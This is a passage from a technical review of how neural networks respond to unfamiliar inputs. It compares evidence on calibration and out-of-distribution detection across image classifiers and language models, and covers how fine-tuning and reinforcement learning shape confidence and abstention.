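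This also limits how much entropy can rise. When cross-entropy training has fully fitted the output biases, the average prediction over the training set equals the class frequencies. Since entropy is concave, the mean entropy of the predictions can't exceed the entropy of the class frequencies. A model trained on a 95/5 split therefore has a mean entropy of at most 0.20 nats on its training data, and full reversion can raise the mean by no more than that.

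Individual inputs can behave differently from the mean. Suppose an input's signal contributes 6 to the logit gap in favour of its own class, and the biases contribute log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the common class. As the signal fades, entropy changes as follows, in nats:

| Signal remaining | 50/50 labels | 95/5, input from common class | 95/5, input from rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
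| Half | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the rare class, entropy rises to its maximum and then falls almost back to where it started. A threshold of 0.5 nats would flag a moderately unfamiliar example of a rare disease but not a completely unfamiliar one, which the model would confidently label as healthy.

Kang and colleagues traced the mechanism most closely in networks with ten classes of about equal size, so for classification this is mainly a prediction from the hypothesis. Their result on the last-layer bias suggests the prediction may not hold exactly. If a 95/5 dataset had equally many examples of each class next to the boundary, the bias would be zero and the default would be an even split. Label balance does affect detection in other work. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) identifies a class-dependent bias that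 separates detectors trained on imbalanced labels from those trained on balanced ones, and corrects for it during training.

Developers can also choose training targets that give a more useful default. Kang and colleagues used a task where a correct label earned 1, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 on average. The optimal constant prediction for a model that predicts rewards therefore favours abstaining. On four image datasets, this model abstained more often as inputs moved further from the training data. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training data. It earned similar rewards to the reward-predicting model on familiar inputs but lower rewards on OOD ones, and the gap grew as inputs moved further away.

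### Why this doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs scaled up without limit, so it is compatible with reversion even though the two seem opposed. Suppose a ReLU network without biases has a gap of 6 between its top two logits on a familiar image, and a gap of 0.6 on an unfamiliar image with equally large pixel values. Its output is much flatter for the unfamiliar image, but multiplying that image's pixel values by 10 raises the gap to 6.

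Kang and colleagues instead changed the content of the images, by rotating digits, blurring faces or replacing photographs with sketches, and their theory covers only inputs within a ball of fixed radius. A network can therefore respond weakly to unfamiliar content and still become certain if someone scales that content up far enough. But bounding the inputs doesn't guarantee reversion, because Hein and colleagues also got high confidence from scaled noise after forcing it back into the valid pixel range.

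Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) reconcile the results similarly in *Exactness at Inference*. They attribute convergence to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and softmax, and expect divergence in unnormalised networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs. But softmax alone can't explain why a classifier reverts, because the networks in the ReLU theorem also end in softmax, and their outputs converge to a single class.

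Rocha and colleagues also tested GELU, the activation function for which Ulmer and Cinà had left the question open. They trained 15 small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 of them grew without limit as x moved away from that range in either direction. Smooth activation functions therefore do not always prevent unbounded growth.

Normalisation guarantees a limit on a transformer's outputs only if it comes right before the output layer. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that normalisation inside the network isn't enough, because residual connections carry unnormalised activations past it.

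### Larger models and transformers

Later measurements support the overlap step better than the shrinking step. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) found both in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After subtracting the overall mean, the features of near-OOD images were 0.84 times as long as those of training images, and the features of far-OOD images were 0.76 times as long. About 72% of the squared length of in-distribution features lay in directions that the last layer uses, compared with 65% for OOD features. These differences are modest, and some of the difference in length may arise because the model was trained on the comparison images, rather than because the other images were OOD.

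In larger models, OOD inputs often don't have shorter features than training inputs. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) evaluated 44 ImageNet classifiers, including many vision transformers, and plotted feature lengths for a range of them. Natural OOD images often had longer features than ImageNet images, whether or not the model had extra pretraining, while noise images mostly had shorter ones. They attribute earlier reports of shorter OOD features mainly to simple networks and very long training.

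Even so, OOD images tended to receive lower confidence. With the MSP threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the 44 models accepted 52.7% of OOD images on average, compared with the 95% expected from an uninformative score. Acceptance rates for OOD images ranged from 27.0% for a large vision transformer to 72.0% for a ResNet-50. Outputs can therefore be flatter without shorter features, because a long feature vector can still give small gaps between logits if it doesn't point clearly towards any one class.

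Direction probably matters most in transformers, because a normalisation layer just before the classifier removes most differences in length, as Abrahao notes for vision transformers. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) offers evidence of a change in direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a pretrained vision transformer, a few features consistently dominated for in-distribution images. For OOD images, those features were weaker and the activity spread to others. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar loss of structure in a digit classifier, comparing inputs by the gradients of the classifier's output with respect to its weights. By this measure, unseen letters had uniformly low similarity to training digits of every class.

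Kang and colleagues did not test any models that generate text. For next-token prediction, the optimal constant is the overall frequency of each token in the training text, a distribution spread over many tokens but far from uniform. Many language models normalise the vector that enters their last layer and have no biases in that layer, so their output can't default to the biases when the signal is weak. To revert to the optimal constant, such a model would need a final vector pointing in a direction that produces the token frequencies.

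## Comparing better and worse calibrated models

Testing the calibration claim requires comparing models with different calibration errors on the same inputs, whereas the experiments on reversion changed the inputs to each model. Correcting overconfidence flattens outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but usually on familiar ones too, so the two may be no easier to tell apart. The methods that improve both calibration and detection usually also change something else, such as accuracy or the training data.

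### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling gives the cleanest comparison because it changes a model's calibration without changing its weights or accuracy. For an overconfident model, the fitted T is normally above 1, so the better-calibrated version necessarily has flatter outputs on OOD data. Only its ability to separate OOD data needs measuring.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the ECE of several residual networks, and how well MSP detected OOD inputs, before and after temperature scaling. For the image classifiers in this table, the OOD inputs come from other image datasets. For eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from US hospitals, they are real records with one variable multiplied by 10.

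| Training data | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.38% | 0.31% | 0.983 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47% | 1.28% | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.33% | 4.39% | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| eICU | 1.81% | 1.17% | 0.479 | 0.479 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, ECE fell by about 70% and detection hardly changed. The eICU result was inevitable because the classifier predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, and with only two classes, changing the temperature can't reorder the inputs. Four of the five tabular tasks in the study have only two classes.

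Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that temperature scaling improved detection by 1% or less in all their experiments, and they decline to conclude that calibration helps detection. However, some of their image results changed by more than 1%. Detection got worse for the digit classifier, while the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values multiplied by 10 rose from 0.880 to 0.931.

Temperature scaling had a clearer effect on a related task, telling a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, fitted T for 484 ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images and tested them on another 45,000. Most models got better at this task after scaling. Those that improved tended to have a fitted T below 1, which makes outputs more peaked, while those with a T above 1, which makes outputs flatter, tended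 to get worse.

One can also choose T to improve detection, ignoring calibration. A detector called ODIN combines a higher temperature with a small change to the input image. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) applied ODIN to 525 classifiers with T = 2, chosen because it worked best on a sample of seven. ODIN beat MSP for most classifiers and did worse for some. For one large vision transformer, the gain in AUROC was 0.4% on the OOD classes easiest to detect and 9% on the hardest. Every classifier got the same T, however well calibrated it was, so these gains are not evidence that calibration improves detection.

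### Training losses that reduce calibration error

Temperature scaling leaves what a network has learned unchanged, but a different training loss can alter it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Reliable Predictions with Mutual-Transport Ensemble*, compared standard cross-entropy training with several losses designed to improve calibration:

- DCA and MDCA penalise the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and MDCA does so for every class.
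- MMCE penalises a smoother measure of calibration error.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.
- DTDP drops low-confidence examples from the training set every few epochs.
- MTE, their own method, trains the main network alongside one or two smaller ones and pulls its predictions towards theirs, which are softer than the true labels.

They also tested an ensemble of three networks. The table lists their results for CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, as the far-OOD set. The detection scores use MSP. Liu and colleagues trained both a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 but don't specify which one the detection scores come from, so the table lists the ECE of each.

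| Method | ECE, ResNet-34 | ECE, ResNet-50 | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.81% | 10.39% | 0.773 | 0.854 |
| MMCE | 6.58% | 4.71% | 0.766 | 0.776 |
| DCA | 6.53% | 5.85% | 0.760 | 0.832 |
| Ensemble of three | 2.95% | 4.40% | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| Focal loss | 1.55% | 1.21% | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Focal loss + MDCA | 1.30% | 1.02% | 0.784 | 0.875 |
| Focal loss + DTDP | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.791 | 0.831 |
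| MTE, two small networks | 0.75% | 0.72% | 0.813 | 0.869 |
| MTE, one small network | 0.65% | 0.86% | 0.815 | 0.873 |

All eight alternatives had a lower ECE than cross-entropy training. For near-OOD images, methods with lower ECE also tended to detect them better. The Spearman correlation between low ECE and high AUROC was 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. For far-OOD images, the correlation was only 0.43 to 0.48, depending on which network's ECE is used, and five of the eight alternatives detected these images worse than cross-entropy did.

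Much of the agreement comes from MTE. Without its two rows, the correlation is about 0.6 for near-OOD images and close to zero for far-OOD ones. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures are weak evidence for a general rule.

Differences in accuracy could also help explain the near-OOD result. The ensemble and the two versions of MTE were the most accurate models and the best at near-OOD detection, and accuracy predicts near-OOD AUROC about as well as ECE does, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.83. Liu and colleagues changed the training loss, which affected both calibration and accuracy, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

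The effect of a loss function can also depend heavily on the training data. MMCE had the best far-OOD AUROC of all nine methods when the training set was CIFAR-10 (0.975), but the worst when it was CIFAR-100 (0.776).

Lower ECE also did little to help separate correct from incorrect predictions on familiar classes. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy training achieved an AUROC of 0.869 on this task, and the five other single-network methods, excluding MTE, scored between 0.866 and 0.870. On CIFAR-10, the same five methods improved on cross-entropy, but mostly by less than 0.01.

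Label smoothing shows why a loss can reduce overconfidence without helping to detect unfamiliar inputs. It moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. With ten classes and a typical setting, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. A network that fits these labels exactly has an entropy of 0.50 nats on its training inputs, compared with zero for ordinary labels. The labels don't determine its entropy on unfamiliar inputs. If smoothing raised that entropy only from 0.6 to 0.8 nats, the network's predictions on unfamiliar data would be flatter and perhaps better calibrated, but the entropy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would shrink from 0.6 to 0.3 nats. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also softens the targets and could have the same effect.

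### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017. As they added networks, the distribution of entropy on images from unknown classes shifted towards higher values.

This happens because networks that are individually confident can disagree. Suppose each of four networks gives a probability of 0.97 to a different one of four classes, and 0.01 to each of the others. Each network has an entropy of 0.17 nats, but the average of their predictions is uniform, with an entropy of 1.39 nats. If all four networks gave 0.97 to the same class, the entropy of the average would stay at 0.17. The entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies, so ensembles are at least as flat as their members are on average, on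 any input. They separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better if their members disagree more on the unfamiliar ones.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation*, trained four classifiers of requests to a digital assistant that differed only in their random seeds. For an out-of-domain request, the four models gave very different distributions, some sharply peaked, but the average was close to uniform. On in-domain requests, the models were consistent with each other.

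In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ensembles of three networks cut ECE on CIFAR-100 by more than half. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.804, but far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.854 to 0.834. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.901 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.946 to 0.951. The ensembles were also about two percentage points more accurate than single networks on CIFAR-100, so better calibration may not be the reason for the near-OOD gain on that dataset.

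The evidence for better calibration on shifted data is stronger for ensembles. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on increasingly corrupted images. Calibration worsened for all of them, but ensembles generally stayed the best calibrated, while temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data fell behind as the corruption increased. Low calibration error on shifted data is much better evidence of flat outputs than low calibration error on ordinary test data, because it means that average confidence is close to the model's lower accuracy on the shifted data. But corrupted images still belong to the known classes, so good calibration on them doesn't guarantee that a model can detect new classes.

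Because training many networks is expensive, Wu and colleagues approximated an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs one trained network many times on the same input, switches off a random set of its units each time, and averages the outputs. They tested it on CLINC, a dataset of short requests in 150 categories, with 1,000 further requests that fit none of them. They report the divergence of the outputs from a uniform distribution, and subtracting it from ln 150 = 5.01 gives the entropy in nats:

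| Passes averaged | Mean entropy, in-domain | Mean entropy, OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.42 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.74 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.77 | 2.06 |

Averaging made outputs flatter on both in-distribution and OOD requests, but entropy rose about three times as much on OOD requests, and the difference between the two means nearly doubled. Wu and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of OOD requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In an LSTM, an older kind of language network, averaging 100 passes raised F1 from 50 to 70 for MSP and from 68 to 72 for entropy. The gains were similar for BERT, a small transformer. F1 depends on the threshold, so part of the large gain for MSP may come from a better-placed threshold rather than a better ranking.

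Wu and colleagues call this process calibration, meaning that it moves OOD outputs towards uniform. They don't report ECE, so the flatter model could be better or worse calibrated on in-domain requests. Their model is also a classifier with 150 fixed labels. A model that writes free text can continue most sentences in many acceptable ways, so its entropy may respond differently.

Dropout can improve OOD detection while making confidence less informative about familiar inputs. Galil and colleagues (2022) applied it to 11 ImageNet networks, using the entropy of the averaged output as the score. Accuracy barely changed, but the score separated correct from incorrect predictions less well than ordinary MSP for every network. For VGG-11, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.843. On images from new classes, the same procedure improved detection, particularly for the classes that were easier to detect.

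### Training on outliers

Another approach is to show the model unfamiliar inputs during training and teach it to give flat outputs on them. This is known as outlier exposure. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined it with a calibration penalty in a method called OECC. They first trained a classifier normally and then fine-tuned it with the loss

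L = cross-entropy + λ₁ (A − C)² + λ₂ Σ_outliers Σ_k |1/K − p_k|

Here A is the classifier's training accuracy, C is its average confidence on the training data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The second term pulls confidence towards accuracy, and the third pulls the output on each outlier towards the uniform distribution. For the image classifiers, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small images from the internet. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from it and tested detection on eight other image sets.

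They also added the two new terms one at a time, which makes it possible to see how much each contributes:

| Training data | Terms added to cross-entropy | AUROC | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.893 | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier term | 0.967 | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier and calibration terms | 0.984 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.731 | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier term | 0.916 | 71.3% |
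| CIFAR-100 | Outlier and calibration terms | 0.918 | 73.1% |

The outlier term accounted for about four fifths of the improvement in AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 99% of it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, adding the calibration term raised the false alarm rate from 26.8% to 28.9% at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. Its clearer benefit was recovering some of the accuracy lost by adding the outlier term.

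The full method also lowered ECE on held-out CIFAR-100 images and on a set of film reviews. But Papadopoulos and colleagues compared it only with the original classifier, so either term could have caused the drop. They didn't test the calibration term without the outlier term, which would have been the most direct test of the calibration claim. The OECC results are good evidence that one procedure can improve both calibration and detection, but weak evidence that better calibration causes better detection.

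Outlier exposure clearly makes the outputs flatter. Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifier was highly confident on many photographs of places. Afterwards, its outputs on them were close to uniform, which is what the loss rewards. The effect depends on how unfamiliar the new inputs are. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC was 0.997 on random noise but only 0.787 on CIFAR-10 images, which are much closer to its training data.

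Outlier exposure also worked for small text classifiers, with Wikipedia articles as the outliers. On the film-review classifier, OECC had an average AUROC of 0.938 across ten kinds of unfamiliar text, compared with 0.893 for an earlier form of outlier exposure. The two methods differ in the calibration term and in how they measure distance from uniform, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

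### Surveys of existing ImageNet classifiers

Surveys of existing models can cover far more cases than training experiments, but the models they compare differ in architecture, size, accuracy and training data as well as calibration. In the largest of these surveys, Galil and colleagues tested the 525 classifiers on images from classes outside the 1,000 that the models could output. They took the images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, after removing classes that overlapped with the known ones. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class.

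They built a separate test for each classifier:

1. They computed the classifier's average confidence on 150 images from every unknown class.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. They selected 11 groups, from those with the lowest confidence (severity 0) to those with the highest (severity 10).
4. They measured detection on 50 other images from each class.

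Detection became harder as severity increased and was close to chance at severity 10. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Accuracy was the best predictor of detection, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60 to 0.73 from severity 0 to 8. In-distribution ranking, meaning how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions on known classes, had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, ranking was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for accuracy. The quality of confidence scores seems to matter more once models are all fairly accurate.

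However, ranking and calibration are different properties, and Galil and colleagues did not correlate ECE with OOD detection. The nearest evidence is indirect. Across the 484 models in the 2022 study, low ECE had a correlation of 0.5 with good in-distribution ranking, and good ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with OOD detection. If two of the correlations among three variables are a and b, the third must lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Here that range is −0.57 to 1.00, so low ECE could go with either better or worse detection.

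The relationship also varied by type of model. Better-calibrated models ranked their predictions better among 33 ResNets (a correlation of 0.74), but worse among 28 models of a transformer type called XCiT (a correlation of −0.76). Vision transformers (ViTs) were the best family overall in calibration, ranking and OOD detection, which fits the calibration claim. Within that family, though, larger models tended to have worse ECE but better OOD detection, which had a correlation of 0.91 with size.

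Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one aspect of training. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved ECE, in-distribution ranking and OOD detection. This favours the calibration claim, although distillation may have improved all three by making the models better in general. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved OOD detection without clearly improving ECE, and it made in-distribution ranking worse. The pretraining data included examples of the "unknown" test classes, which one might have expected to make detection harder.

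Most of these results use MSP, but Galil and colleagues repeated the test with entropy, rebuilding the 11 groups so that neither score had an advantage. For the median model, entropy detected unknown classes better than MSP at every severity except 7, 8 and 9. The way a model spreads its remaining probability over the other classes therefore seems to carry some information about unfamiliarity, but less for most of the unknown classes that are hard for the model to distinguish from known ones.

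## What fine-tuning teaches a language model to do when it does not know

A network trained from scratch tends to revert to the label frequencies of its whole training set when given unfamiliar images. A language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so its fine-tuning data mix questions it can answer with questions it can't. The labels or rewards developers attach to the questions it can't answer strongly affect how it later responds to unfamiliar ones, including whether its output is flat or peaked.

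### The blind guess

Suppose half of the questions in a fine-tuning set concern facts that the pretrained model never learned. Training has few existing associations to build on for these questions, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. In their 2024 study, Kang and colleagues call the best distribution of this kind a "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

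The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the fine-tuning loss, and s_i is the label or reward function for example i. Because P must be the same for every question, the blind guess is a best single prediction for the unfamiliar examples alone. Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns to output the blind guess for those examples and defaults to it on unfamiliar questions after training.

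The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, and two sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers. Unfamiliarity was scored with the pretrained model, which was given a few worked examples followed by the question. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer a probability below about 0.70 (a negative log probability above 0.36). A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so they were unfamiliar only relative to pretraining.

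Kang and colleagues then changed the labels or rewards for unfamiliar examples and kept the other training details fixed. The entropies below are those of the blind guesses themselves, in nats:

| Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Blind guess | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letters, evenly spread over A to D | 0.25 on each letter | 1.39 |
| Labels split evenly between B and C | 0.5 on B, 0.5 on C | 0.69 |
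| Label "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Reward: +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | Any mix of A to D | 0 to 1.39 |
| Reward: +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Abstain | 0 |
| Reward model, all responses correct | Reward of 1 | 0 |
| Reward model, all responses wrong | Reward of 0 | 0 |

### Labels that set the default

For the first two treatments, Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on MMLU, training each model to predict the target answer with the cross-entropy loss. Under this loss, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. On familiar questions, both models gave more probability to the correct letter. As questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the other's approached an even split between B and C.

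The B/C result also distinguishes the blind guess from a return to the label frequencies of the whole training set. Half of the fine-tuning examples were familiar, with labels spread evenly over the four letters, so B and C each made up 37.5% of all labels, and A and D each made up 12.5%. That mixture has an entropy of 1.26 nats, nearly twice that of the B/C split.

Kang and colleagues plotted average probabilities, with standard deviations, and did not report entropy. As with an ensemble, the average can be flat even if the individual predictions are confident. The 1.39 nats in the table is therefore an upper limit on the mean entropy of the individual predictions.

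The TriviaQA experiment used three sets of labels. A model fine-tuned on the correct answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned with the label "I don't know" on every unfamiliar example gave that reply more often instead. A third model was fine-tuned on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its replies at test time did not vary with familiarity. How a model replies to unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which training questions carry the label, not only on how many do.

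A model that has learned to abstain in this way should have low entropy on the least familiar questions, because it is nearly certain to begin the same short phrase. Suppose it gives 0.98 to the right answer on a familiar question, splits its probability evenly between an answer and "I don't know" on a half-known one, and gives 0.98 to "I don't know" on an unknown one. Over these two options, its entropies are 0.10, 0.69 and 0.10 nats. An entropy threshold of 0.5 nats would flag the half-known question but miss the unknown one, so in this case an operator would do better to look for the phrase itself.

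### Rewards that set the default

Reinforcement learning scores the responses a model generates instead of giving it target answers, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Kang and colleagues gave their MMLU models a fifth option, E, for abstaining. A correct answer received a reward of 2 and a wrong answer −3, while abstaining received −3 in one model and 0 in the other. A random guess among the four answers has an average reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, so the first model should guess when it does not know the answer and the second should abstain. Both models behaved as predicted on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining receives 0, answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

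Many benchmarks also encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists this as one reason standard training makes models overconfident.

The rewards don't determine how flat the guesses are. If the four letters are equally common among unfamiliar questions, always answering B earns −1.75 on average, the same as guessing at random. Under cross-entropy, by contrast, a model that gave B a probability of 0.97 and each other letter 0.01 would have a mean loss of 3.46 nats, compared with 1.39 for the uniform distribution. Kang and colleagues describe their model's responses as random guesses, but some of the flatness may come from the supervised fine-tuning it went through before reinforcement learning.

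Kang and colleagues' last experiments concern reward models, which predict how good a response is and supply the rewards when checking every response is impractical. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, predictions for unfamiliar inputs drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards 0 when all were wrong. Both defaults are confident, but the first is more harmful. They trained one reward model on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama 2 didn't know, and it overestimated rewards for unfamiliar names. They trained another on responses from Llama 2 itself, so its unfamiliar examples were mostly wrong and had low rewards. After reinforcement learning, 53% of the facts stated in the generated biographies were true with the first reward model, compared with 64% with the second.

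These experiments support a causal claim because only the treatment of unfamiliar examples changed. But they cover only one 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for narrow tasks. A chat model's fine-tuning data mix correct answers, guesses and refusals, and its blind guess is much harder to predict. Kang and colleagues also do not show what happens with partly familiar questions.

### Why pretrained models are calibrated

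The difference between cross-entropy and reward also affects calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). The pretrained model's probabilities for the answer choices A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. After post-training, the probabilities matched much less well.

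*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, it could lower its cross-entropy loss by reducing the probability of its top answer on all of them. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Pretraining should make such adjustments if they are easy to learn, which requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything. Rewarding correct answers gives no comparable incentive.

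One study ran more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, it sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even some with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

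One of the four datasets was SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. This is probably the closest to a test on unfamiliar facts among the calibration studies here, although a question that is hard for one model may be familiar to another. The results support the calibration claim for pretrained models. A model that is calibrated on hard questions and gets only 20% of them right must have an average confidence of about 0.2. An answer distribution whose largest share is 0.2 has an entropy of at least ln 5 = 1.61 nats. This is entropy over meanings, estimated from repeated sampling, and Nakkiran and colleagues didn't measure the entropy of individual tokens.

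### What post-training does to calibration on familiar benchmarks

More recent models show the same loss of calibration as GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They also ran the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. The table lists the ECE, which they computed over all four options:

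| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.64% | 11.76% | 16.66% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.72% | 7.96% | 10.87% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.25% | 23.95% | 24.15% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 3.97% | 11.34% | 13.73% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.19% | 38.35% | 42.14% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.28% | 22.26% | 24.53% |

On average, ECE rose from 6.2% to 22.0%, even though accuracy improved for every model. Most of the increase came from the training, not the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked each model whether a given answer was true. The probability of "true" was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when the user supplied it. Formatting alone can therefore change a model's confidence substantially, so differences in format can affect comparisons between familiar and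 unfamiliar questions.

Sources disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning worsens calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a reinforcement-learning method made the model's confidence less reliable. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU whichever instruction dataset is used, and recommends label smoothing during supervised fine-tuning. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues may reconcile these results. It predicts calibration only on data similar to what the model was trained on with cross-entropy, and a general instruction dataset may contain little that resembles an MMLU question.

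*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence after preference training to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched them would favour it by 70 to 30, but preference training typically pushes the model well past that ratio. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

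GPT-4's calibration plots and the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use MMLU, a benchmark that has been public for years and on which these models mostly do well. They show that post-training makes outputs too peaked on familiar kinds of question, but they don't compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. A model's outputs could in principle become more peaked on both while the difference between them remains.

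### Entropy loss in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied how this changes entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which works roughly as follows:

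1. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, 16 in this case.
2. A program scores each response.
3. Training raises the probability of every token in responses that scored above the group's average, and lowers it in those that scored below.

Jin and colleagues found that the tokens whose probability training raises are the main cause of falling entropy. A response that is already likely is sampled more often, so if it is correct, training reinforces it more often and alternatives lose probability. After training on about 17,000 maths problems, the model's average entropy was 0.118 nats per token, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had risen from 20% to 44%. Training on only 616 similar problems left entropy at 0.024 nats, about a fifth as much, with an average accuracy of 45%. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy on the same benchmarks but very different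 entropy.

Calibration deteriorated as entropy fell. Before training, correct responses were on average more probable than incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them. Penalizing entropy made overconfidence worse, and adding a bonus for entropy reduced it. Jin and colleagues varied the bonus directly, so their results are better evidence of a link between entropy and calibration than a comparison of unrelated models would be.

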